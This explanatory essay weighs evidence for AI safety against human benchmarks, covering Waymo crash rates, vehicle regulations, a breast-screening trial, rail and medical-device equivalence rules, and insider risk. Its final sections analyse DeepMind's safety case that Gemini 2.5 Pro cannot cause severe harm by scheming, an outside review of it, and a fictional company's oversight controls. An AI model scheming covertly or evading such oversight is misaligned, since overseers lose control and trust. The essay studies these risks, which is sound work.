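All of this evidence is about one company. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and its competitors mostly don't. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files federal crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types, not crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

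### The careful and competent driver

Some critics think the human benchmark in these comparisons is too easy to beat, as the title of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests. The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below this benchmark does not make a driverless car "safe".

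British law uses a stricter comparison. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge human drivers by the same standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

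An invented example shows how far this standard can be from the average. Suppose people drive carefully for 95% of their miles and have one injury crash per million of those miles. For the other 5%, they are impaired or distracted and have ten per million. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car with a rate of 1.2 would have 17% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver, but 20% more than the careful one.

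Waymo's lead over the average driver is so large that it may well meet the stricter standard too. On the institute's figures, careful drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo. Nobody can check this directly, because no agency records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. As a partial substitute, a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, almost the same as its lead over drivers in general. But people who drive newer cars aren't necessarily more careful.

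The British principles are still a draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on June 17, proposes to require that the vehicles be as safe as careful and competent drivers, but not to require more. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that trying to impose one would delay the safety gains. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was due to close on September 9, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarizes parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full set of rules.

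The draft contains no numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant crash rates, and those rates would be available only after the government had approved the vehicle. The department proposes to test behavior instead, including control of the vehicle, anticipation of hazards and obedience to traffic rules. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as they are. This substitution step from behavior to outcomes needs a warrant as much as the insurance managers' argument does. The Act requires a result, but the evidence at approval would be largely about how the car drives. The government would check the results afterward, in a yearly report on the fleet.

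The United Nations has adopted similar wording. In June 2026, its vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving that call for safety at least equivalent to that of "a competent and careful human driver" (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules that would bind countries under a 1958 treaty, draft UN Regulation 185, are not yet in force. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do.

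GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) includes a British proposal that would let a manufacturer apply the UN standard in two ways. One is to test for careful behavior, as Britain plans to do. The other is to use a reference driver, a model of a person with fixed abilities, such as a set reaction time. The manufacturer puts the model and the automated car in the same simulated emergency and compares how they do. Waymo uses a reference driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard. That sets a high standard for avoiding a given collision, but it doesn't measure how often a car gets into dangerous situations.

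### A randomized trial of breast screening

The disputes over benchmarks arise because nobody randomly assigns car journeys to people and machines. Swedish researchers did randomly assign mammograms, in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the final results.

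The trial took place within Sweden's national screening program and enrolled 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's scans, which is the standard procedure. In the other group, an AI system first scored the scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

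The main measure was interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. This measures harm better than the number of cancers found, because screening also finds some tumors that would never have made the woman ill. Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cases against 93.

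The trial does not establish the 12% reduction that news reports described. The observed difference was 11 cases, and chance alone would typically move the difference between two such counts by about 13. The researchers set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the result met that test.

The AI group did better on other measures. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do and, in an earlier analysis, found 29% more cancers with no increase in false alarms, as The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports. The AI-supported method caught significantly more cancers than standard double reading, which caught 73.8%. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got an all-clear, according to epocrates.

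MASAI is good evidence for judging by results. For most women the AI method removed the second reader, so a reviewer who insisted on the same checks would have rejected it. A study measuring agreement with the usual decisions might have counted many of the extra cancers detected as errors, because the AI's advice led to different decisions in those cases. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial shows the safety of an AI and a radiologist working together, not of an AI reading scans alone.

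The insurance company could copy the design by randomly assigning each new claim to a clerk or the model, then having experts investigate the decisions. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of one serious error in 3,000 claims from the clerks' one in 2,000, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 235,000 claims in each group, which is nearly two years of the office's work.

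### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Interval cancers were common enough in MASAI for the researchers to compare about 175 of them. Road deaths are much rarer per mile. Take a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and suppose that a driverless fleet has had no deaths at all. By the rule of three, the number of miles n that the fleet must drive to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers is about 3 divided by the human rate:

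n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A single death raises the requirement sharply.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Driving these distances would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. If the fleet were 20% safer, it would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that it was safer at all. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 44, a difference barely larger than random variation would explain.

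The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.09 partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles the study covered, but a fleet of human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of doing the same.

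Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the calculation, but the company does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. In the meantime, it offers simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulation reproduces the behavior of everyone else on the road.

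### Objections and replies

A lower total number of errors can still leave some customers at greater risk. The clerks make about 125 serious errors a year. Suppose the model makes 83, but 50 of those affect the tenth of customers who write poor English. If the clerks' errors were spread evenly, about 12 a year affected that group, so its risk has quadrupled while everyone else's has dropped by more than two-thirds. Supporters of outcome comparison reply that the company should measure results for each group, and the British draft already tells manufacturers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

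That reply is right in principle, but collecting enough data takes longest for small groups. Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes with cyclists. They estimated a rate 19% higher than for human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger and more recent data show 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes, which suggests that the early figure was noise. Even perfect data would not settle whether a gain for most customers justifies a greater risk to a few.

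Past miles are also weak evidence about rare events that hit a whole fleet. Most crashes involve one driverless car at a time, so each new mile adds some information. But a fault that every car shares can affect many of them at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in the streets. A fleet of 1,000 cars in service for 2,000 days has 2 million car-days of experience, but only 2,000 days on which the city could have lost power. By the rule of three, 2,000 days without a fleet-wide failure are compatible with one every 667 days, or about every 22 months, however many cars are in the fleet.

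Defenders can answer that many human drivers also do badly at the same time, for instance on ice, and that a fleet-wide failure is counted in the statistics once it happens. They can also simulate power cuts in advance. But a simulation is evidence about how the system responds, so anyone who relies on it is no longer comparing only results.

The last objection is that the software changes after the measurement. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions, and its recalls show that a released version can have faults. Each new version starts with no miles of its own. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the company had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the next six months, or nearly 4 million a week. At that pace, a new version would need about 16 months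 to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

This objection has a good answer when the harms are common. Waymo's fleet would have about 15 injury crashes a week at the human rate and two or three at its usual rate, so the company would soon notice if a release were as dangerous as a human driver. Waymo's record has also been fairly steady across versions. In studies published in 2017, 2024 and 2026, the crash rate of Waymo, or of the Google project it grew out of, was 64%, 55% and 68% below the human rate. The new UN rules limit the problem further by excluding systems that modify themselves while driving, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Bennett Jones.

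None of this helps with deaths or with the decision to release a version. For that decision, Waymo tests each new version against acceptance criteria and argues in a safety case that it is safe enough. It uses the crash comparison only afterward, to check whether that process works.

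## The view that the comparison holds only under stated conditions

A new system has no track record when it comes up for approval. Regulators in older industries often let its maker cite the record of an existing system, as long as the two are alike in certain ways. People who want to treat AI the same way accept that the record of human workers can count in its favor, but they expect the company to state what the workers and the AI must have in common, check each similarity and analyze any differences.

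### The European rail rule

European rail law contains a detailed version of this test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out how a railway company must assess the risk of a change to its equipment, operations or organization, so it can apply when a railway reorganizes its staff.

The company first decides whether the change is significant for safety. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether the company could monitor and reverse it, and how it adds to other recent changes. If these railway rules applied to the insurance office, replacing 50 clerks with a model would almost certainly count as significant, partly because the company could not easily reverse the change after dismissing them.

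*Guidance on the CSM RA* (2018), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explains that a company may not split a significant change into small ones to avoid the risk assessment. The company itself still decides whether a change is significant. The regulator may check how it decided, but the independent body that reviews the risk assessment has no power to question the decision.

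For a significant change, the company describes the system, its surroundings and its own assumptions, then lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard. It can show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable by following a recognized code of practice, by comparing the system with a reference system, or by estimating the risk directly. The European Commission defines a reference system as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level" that can serve as a standard for judging another. It must meet four requirements:

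1. Its use has already shown that it is acceptably safe, and it would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system. Interfaces are the points where a system interacts with people or other systems.
3. It operates under similar conditions.
4. Its environment is similar.

The regulation requires that a system with a good record "would therefore still qualify for approval". The word "therefore" could suggest that a good record is enough. The rule it replaced did not contain that word, and the European Railway Agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (2022), which explains the earlier rule, treats approval as a separate check. The separate check matters because an old system may have run safely for decades on technology that nobody would accept now.

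The regulation also never defines "similar", so the company has to argue for the similarity and the independent assessor has to judge the argument. The regulation is stricter about reusing an earlier assessment of the same system, which another assessor has to accept only if the system will work under "the same" conditions.

If the reference system meets all four requirements, the company can treat the risks from the hazards it covers as acceptable, with no further analysis. This doesn't extend to hazards that the old system never posed. The company's main task is therefore to find where the new system differs from the old one. For each difference, it must show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference system, a code of practice or a direct estimate. If it can't, it must add safety measures.

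The Office of Rail and Road doubts that years of service alone can prove a technical system safe when its failures have to be very rare. The regulation's design target for a failure that could directly kill many people is one in a billion operating hours, about the same as for an airliner. A thousand units running ten hours a day would need more than 800 years without a failure to show that they meet this target, by the rule of three. The regulator therefore expects the new system to also match the old one's engineering, including its redundancy (duplicate or separate parts that keep a system safe when one fails).

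### Substantial equivalence in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar comparison for medical devices. Under its 510(k) procedure, a maker compares its new device with a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. About 98% of the devices that need a review before sale go through this procedure, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*.

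The agency's guidance, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), quotes the legal test, which requires a new device to have the same intended use as its predicate. The device must also have the same technology, or the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".

One of the guidance's examples is a surgical device whose predicate treats only external injuries. If the maker wants surgeons to use the new device inside the body, the earlier review may provide little evidence about the risk of infection there. In another example, the maker of a device that the FDA has cleared for destroying small areas of heart tissue wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. This treatment requires creating long lines of scar tissue in a maze-like pattern, which makes damage to the heart and nearby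 organs more likely. The FDA treats this as a new use that needs full approval, even though the technology is similar.

A maker also may not match the intended use of one device and the technology of another, a practice the FDA calls a "split predicate". The insurance managers might do the same by citing the clerks to show that people can decide claims safely, and a bank's customer-service model to show that the technology is safe. Neither record would show that a model can decide claims safely.

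How strictly to read "equivalent" has been an issue from the start. In 1976, a congressional committee wrote that the term should be read narrowly where safety and effectiveness require it, but not where the differences are unrelated to them (quoted in FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*). According to the 2014 guidance, new devices commonly use different technology from their predicates, but the FDA rarely rejects one for raising different questions.

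Critics worry about chains of comparisons. A predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and the chain can go back to devices already on sale when the law was enacted in May 1976. Suppose that trials cannot detect a 5% increase in failures, and that each new device fails 5% more often than its predicate. After ten steps, the failure rate is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the original. After 15, it has more than doubled, although the device passed its comparison at every step. RAPS's *FDA Issues Guidance on Substantial Equivalence* cites metal-on-metal hip implants as a case in which failing to appreciate the differences between successive devices had disastrous effects on patients.

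The FDA asks for more evidence as a device differs more from its predicate. In 2018 it published *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))*, which deals with devices whose technology differs from the predicate's. It has also drafted guidance on when makers need clinical data, as part of a commitment to strengthen the 510(k) program. A maker may not rely on a predicate that the agency itself has removed from the market, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *FDA action on a premarket notification*.

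These measures make each comparison more demanding, but they don't require a maker to compare its newest device with the first in the chain, so small losses of safety can still add up.

A company that updates its model every few months could build a long chain of versions within a few years. If the insurance office compared each version only with the one before, the tenth could be much worse than the clerks without failing any test. The rail rule partly addresses this by requiring a company to consider recent small changes together. The office could go further and compare every version with the clerks' original record.

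### Safety application conditions

A safety claim about a component usually depends on how the buyer uses the component. The assumptions under which the claim holds are called safety application conditions. For example, the maker of a railway signal might show that the signal is safe between −25°C and 55°C if someone inspects it every year. A railway that skips the inspections can no longer rely on the maker's claim.

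For technical systems assessed by failure rate, the regulation requires the company to record such conditions and pass them to whoever must show that the component works safely in the railway. When one company passes a hazard to another, the European Commission does not regard the hazard as controlled until the recipient has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution. The EU's rail agency (ERA) adds in its *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022) that a company must check how a new or modified part fits into the system, however small the change. If a maker does not know exactly where its product will operate, the Office of Rail and Road tells it to record its assumptions. These set the first limits on the product's use, and the eventual operator must review them.

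A developer selling a model to the insurance office might list similar conditions. The model's error rate might hold only for one version of the model and for claims in English with every photograph attached. The office could then check whether its files and software met those conditions. If a fifth of its claims came in Spanish, the office would need separate evidence for those.

At present the office would struggle to obtain such a list. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. It builds on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about one risk. It concludes that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, but that the leading developers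 do not provide them.

### What the management of human insiders can lend

Employers have long experience of deciding whom to trust with money, data and keys. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, a former director of security for the UK Parliament, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, consider how much of that experience applies to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they argue that the definition also fits an AI system if "entity" replaces "person".

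Proponents of this view divide an employer's protective measures into those it takes before trusting someone, those it takes afterward, and foundations such as governance and culture. The measures it takes afterward carry over best to AI.

| Practice with people | Nearest practice with AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity documents, criminal record and work history | Read the model's documentation and test its honesty and competence | Only by analogy |
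| Look for large debts or criminal associates | Examine the training data | No direct equivalent |
| Watch for unusual behavior at work | Monitor what the model does | Yes |
| Limit access to what the job requires | Limit the model's access to files and software | Yes |
| Warn staff that they will be caught | Warn outsiders who might tamper with the model | Only for the outsiders |
| Hold wrongdoers legally responsible | Unclear | Not at present |

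Several of the practices that don't carry over to a model depend on what a clerk has to lose. A clerk who approves a friend's false claim risks a job, a reputation and perhaps a prison sentence. The company can't use these risks to deter a model in the same way. It can sue a supplier, but only after the harm has occurred. Martin and Mercer also find no agreement on who should be accountable for what an AI does.

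In other ways, a model is easier to vet than a person. It can take thousands of tests without getting tired, and the company can repeat them after every update, when the model may behave differently. People can change too. Most known human insider threats became dangerous only after joining, so a careful check at the start would have missed them.

Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI. In a shorter article, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, they write that many of the practices security departments use with staff have "little solid basis in evidence". A clean record is not conclusive either, because capable insiders hide what they do.

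This weakens the first premise of the same-procedure argument, that the human process was acceptably safe. The rail rule lets a company borrow only from a system that has been proven in use. Suppose the insurance office checked every clerk's background and never caught one stealing. The checks may have kept thieves out, or few thieves may have applied, or some may have stolen without getting caught. If the office used the same checks for a model, it would be copying a practice whose effect on the clerks nobody had measured.

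### The rail test applied to the clerks

The insurance office's managers could use the four requirements as a checklist, even though the office is not a railway. The regulation allows for this kind of comparison because it defines a system to include organizational arrangements as well as equipment. The table splits the requirements into separate rows and adds the British regulator's demand for matching redundancy.

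| Requirement | 50 clerks | One model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven acceptably safe in use | One serious error in 2,000 claims | Would borrow this record | Passes if the office counted errors properly |
| Would still win approval today | The regulator accepts the present error rate | Would borrow this approval | Passes |
| Similar functions | Decide claims, and notice or question things the manual omits | Decides claims by the manual | Passes for the written job only |
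| Similar interfaces | See photographs, telephone garages, talk to colleagues | Receives whatever the software puts in the file | Fails |
| Similar operating conditions | Each decides 20 claims a day | Decides all 1,000 | Fails |
| Similar environment | Today's customers, law and weather | The same, at first | Passes at launch, but customers may adapt |
| Similar redundancy | Separate people decide and countersign | One model may do both | Fails unless someone else countersigns |

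Even the row about the clerks' record needs work. The supervisor rereads 50 files a day, or 12,500 in a working year, and at the accepted error rate would find about six serious errors. A count of six is compatible with a true rate from one in 5,700 to one in 960. Ten years of rereading would narrow the range to between about one in 2,600 and one in 1,600, if the clerks' work had not changed over that time. An office with only one year of records would not know its own safety level well enough to use it as evidence of a model's safety.

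The row about today's approval could also change. If other insurers' models came to make far fewer errors than people, a regulator might stop accepting an error rate of one in 2,000 from anybody. The clerks would then be an outdated standard for comparison, a problem the rail agency's guide warns about.

The failure on interfaces comes from replacing the clerks with software, and a faster or more accurate model would not remove it. A clerk who doubts a repair estimate can call the garage, but the model can do so only if the company gives it a telephone line and permission to use it. The failure on operating conditions comes from using one model for the whole office. Fifty copies of the same model, each deciding 20 claims a day, would match the clerks' workload but still share any fault in the model.

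### What to do about a failed row

Some people will object that this test amounts to rejecting every AI system. No language model receives information exactly as a clerk does, and companies buy models to handle more work than one person could. If every model is bound to fail some rows of the table, there seems little point in filling it in.

Under the rail rule, however, the assessment continues after a failed row. The European Railway Agency tells companies to treat the unmet requirement as a deviation and do another round of risk analysis on it. The comparison also works hazard by hazard, so the office can rely on the clerks' record for the hazards they share with the model, and analyze the rest. The rules for medical devices are broadly similar. When the FDA finds that a device is not equivalent to its predicate, the maker can submit better data or seek approval by another route, depending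 on the reason.

An analysis may even favor the model. In the failed row on operating conditions, suppose that one confusing clause in the manual applies to 2% of claims. A clerk who misreads it gets 0.4 claims wrong a day. The supervisor rereads one file in 20, so on average the clerk makes 20 wrong decisions over about ten weeks before the supervisor sees one.

A model that misreads the clause gets 20 claims wrong a day. The chance that the supervisor's sample for the day includes at least one of them is

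1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

On average, the supervisor sees a wrong decision after 1.6 days, by which time the model has made about 31. That is more than the single clerk's 20, but there are 50 clerks who might misread the clause. If each of them is as likely to do so as the model, with probability p, the expected numbers of wrong decisions are

clerks: 50 × p × 20 = 1,000p

model: p × 31 = 31p.

The model does better because its mistakes are frequent enough for the supervisor to spot quickly, and one correction fixes them all. A supervisor who warned the whole office after finding the first mistake would reduce that advantage.

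This result depends on the supervisor recognizing the mistake and the company stopping the model the same day. If the company dismissed the supervisor, the model would lose this advantage. The board could therefore approve the model on condition that someone keeps rereading 5% of the files and has the authority to stop the model. Utah's staged review of prescription renewals is a similar condition.

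Other rows may be harder to repair. For the interfaces, the company would have to find out whether wording in a customer's letter can make the model pay a claim it should refuse. The clerks' record provides almost no evidence about that danger, because clerks do not read customers' letters as instructions from their employer.

The more rows fail, the less the clerks' record contributes. If the office has to analyze its interfaces, workload and redundancy from scratch, it may be taking little more from the clerks than a target of one serious error in 2,000 claims. The European Railway Agency expects companies to estimate risk directly when a system is entirely new. People who think a language model is entirely new in this sense would start from the model's own hazards and leave the clerks out of the argument.

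## The view that AI needs a safety argument of its own

People who hold this view think a language model differs from an employee in too many ways for the employee's record to count for much. They want a company to leave human workers out of the argument, work out how its own AI system could cause harm, and show what prevents each kind of harm. Their best evidence is a safety case Google DeepMind published in 2025. One step relied on a comparison with human staff, and outside reviewers later examined that step closely.

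### The DeepMind safety case

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They considered use inside the company, where a model might write code, help with research or advise on decisions.

The argument has two main claims, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The first is that an AI would need two abilities to cause severe harm: a skill at acting unnoticed that matches the best people's, and a basic awareness of its own situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Let H stand for "the model can cause severe harm", T for the skill at acting unnoticed and A for the awareness. The argument is then

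H implies (T and A);

not T, or not A;

so not H.

This argument is valid, so its conclusion holds if both claims are true. The comparison with people supports part of the first line, that H implies T. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. An AI under comparable oversight would therefore have to be as skilled as those few people to do either.

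A defender can make a good case for this reasoning, since it doesn't require proof that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder. The insurance managers assume their model will try to follow the manual, whereas Phuong and colleagues allow for a model that works against its owner.

The track record with human workers also includes some dishonest people. Google has about 185,000 employees. If one in 1,000 would sabotage the company given the chance, about 185 potential saboteurs work under its code reviews and access limits, and the company still runs. An AI less skilled than the best of them would face controls that have held against more capable people. Google can also decide for itself to apply those controls to its AI.

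### The doubts its authors listed

Phuong and colleagues give several reasons why the comparison might fail, some of which are differences between an AI and an employee. An AI might have an ability that exceeds any person's, such as writing code that its reviewers cannot understand. It might act faster than people can respond. It might also have more opportunities to do harm than any one employee, and so need less skill to succeed at it.

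They also have doubts about the oversight itself. A company might check an AI less carefully than it checks its staff, especially if the AI writes more code than people have time to read. People might trust the AI more than they trust a colleague. Commercial pressure could lead a developer to weaken the controls.

Phuong and colleagues still expected their conclusion to hold in the near future, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and any immediate successors within four months. The outside reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but they found neither an estimate of those risks nor an explanation of why they were acceptable. Under the reviewers' rules, these unresolved defeaters still counted against the case, even though DeepMind had pointed them out first.

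### The outside review

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. Their report appeared in April 2026. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one opinion too early. The team then checked the definitions and the logic. Two members each took one branch of the argument and criticized each other's work. The reviewers also listed ways an AI inside Google could cause severe harm, and wrote counterarguments to the most important parts of the case. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe. This technique comes from safety engineering and offsets authors' tendency to look for evidence that supports their case.

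They had trouble establishing what the case covered. The case did not define severe harm, so they adopted their own threshold of a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, whose products reach billions of people.

The reviewers found that the comparison with employees depends on three premises:

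1. Ordinary workplace oversight has been sufficient to prevent severe harm by insiders.
2. The company will oversee its AI at least as closely as it oversees its staff.
3. AI systems are similar enough to people in the respects that make oversight work.

These closely match the three premises of the same-procedure argument. DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for both and found only a short paragraph asserting the point. They called it "an intuitive analogy" rather than a claim backed by substantial evidence.

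The premise about equally close oversight was hard to assess because the case did not specify who would review the AI's work, who could stop the AI, or how quickly they could do so. On similarity, the reviewers added a point to DeepMind's own list: many copies of a model share the same faults, whereas the people in a department do not. They also noted that human reviewers get tired, work under time pressure and tend to defer to automated advice. If AI helps to write the software that monitors AI, the monitoring is no longer an independent check.

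### The CrowdStrike outage

The reviewers dispute the premise that ordinary oversight has been sufficient, and their main counterexample is an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more, well above the reviewers' threshold. The update went out through a channel with direct access to millions of machines, and the ordinary checks on that channel failed, so causing the damage took no skill at acting unnoticed.

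CrowdStrike's mistake was an accident that ordinary oversight failed to stop, so it is a fair counterexample to DeepMind's assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the AI was scheming. DeepMind could reply that its argument was about sabotage, but its main claim was broader. It held that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", without mentioning scheming. The reviewers understood this wording to be intentional because it matched DeepMind's assumption about oversight.

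The reviewers also cite the trading firm Knight Capital and the French bank Société Générale. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012, which is below the reviewers' own threshold. At Société Générale, one trader's unauthorized positions cost billions of euros. The bank's case is a better answer to the reply about sabotage than CrowdStrike's, because the trader broke the rules deliberately.

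A weaker version of the premise could be consistent with these examples. Companies release enormous numbers of software updates, and very few cause a disaster, so DeepMind could claim that people under ordinary oversight *hardly ever* cause severe harm. It would then need to estimate how often they do. Suppose one in every 10 million changes passes the checks and causes a disaster, and a company's staff make a million changes a year. The company can expect a disaster about once every ten years. If an AI makes 10 million changes a year under the same checks, with the same chance of disaster each time, the company can expect one every year. This problem is easy to miss when the premise says "cannot", because if the chance of disaster is zero, the number of changes makes no difference.

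### How far the review's findings go

The reviewers tested whether the published argument justified its conclusion. They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm, and their report does not show it. People may be able to oversee an AI as well as they oversee staff, but the reviewers objected that DeepMind had not provided evidence of this.

The review may also have held DeepMind's safety case to a standard that DeepMind never meant it to meet. The reviewers judged the case as support for a release, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on one or had published it as research. They did not see any unpublished studies that DeepMind may have had of its oversight. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case before, and they completed only one round of criticism, without the exchange of questions and answers that they recommend for future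 reviews. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers do, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

The findings about the human comparison hold up despite these limits because they depend mostly on what DeepMind published. Readers can check that the case gives no worked examples of oversight, and DeepMind itself raised several of the reviewers' objections.

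### The comparison as a set of substitutions

In August 2026, some of the same people tried to build on DeepMind's argument for a customer, a fictional robotics company that Barrett and colleagues call RobotCorp. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software. It already has a safety case for human-written code, so its safety team looks only at what would change if the agent wrote the code.

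The team found that DeepMind's argument did not transfer. DeepMind had presented it as an argument about what the model was unable to do, but it also depended on oversight inside DeepMind, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. RobotCorp also would not tolerate a single death or a loss of more than $10 million, one-hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. This lower limit makes the premise about people much harder to believe, since employees under ordinary oversight can easily make a $10 million mistake.

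The team then wrote the comparison out as substitution steps, so that each supposed equivalence had its own line and its own warrant.

| What the step treats as equivalent | What the team decided |
|---|---|
| How well oversight works on people, and how well it works on AI | Withdrew the warrant |
| People's skill at acting unnoticed, and an AI's | Recorded a defeater, because nobody had validated the assumption |
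| Lacking the two abilities, and being unable to cause unacceptable harm | Recorded a defeater, because some harm requires neither ability |

The team also asked whether any of these equivalences might be a "felicitous falsehood", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for a simplification that is untrue but close enough to the truth to be useful. Engineers rely on many such simplifications; for example, they treat a slightly curved surface as flat. None of the equivalences between people and AI qualified.

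Barrett and colleagues withdrew the claim about oversight because it contained no quantity, and so no measurement could count for or against it. They wrote that an argument that cannot fail does not help the case. They had not found that oversight works worse on AI.

They replaced it with a testable claim. Testers plant harmful changes among the agent's code, and RobotCorp's checks must catch at least a stated share of them without raising too many false alarms. Every change must match an approved request. Several different tools check it on systems that the agent cannot alter, and two people review any change that affects safety. Four of the ten defeaters raised against the old oversight argument no longer applied, because they attacked the assumption that a human reviewer could outdo the agent, and the new claim doesn't assume this.

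RobotCorp also stopped relying on oversight alone in its safety case. The robots would have physical limits that no software could override, so a dangerous line of code might do no harm even if every reviewer missed it. These limits work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and whether the fault was deliberate or accidental.

### RobotCorp's numbers

The top claim in the new case is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm as a result of three months' use. The team divided this allowance among three causes:

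1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000.

RobotCorp could not establish the total by testing alone, because by the rule of three it would need 30,000 three-month periods without such harm, or 7,500 years. Separate layers of protection make the target more realistic. If the checks missed one harmful change in 200, and the physical limits failed to contain one in 200 of those, only one harmful change in 40,000 would hurt anybody. But this multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently, and the total also depends on how many harmful changes there are.

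The team's division of the allowance is flawed because the whole 1 in 40,000 for scheming goes to harm that arises through the robots' software. That leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems, a danger the team listed separately.

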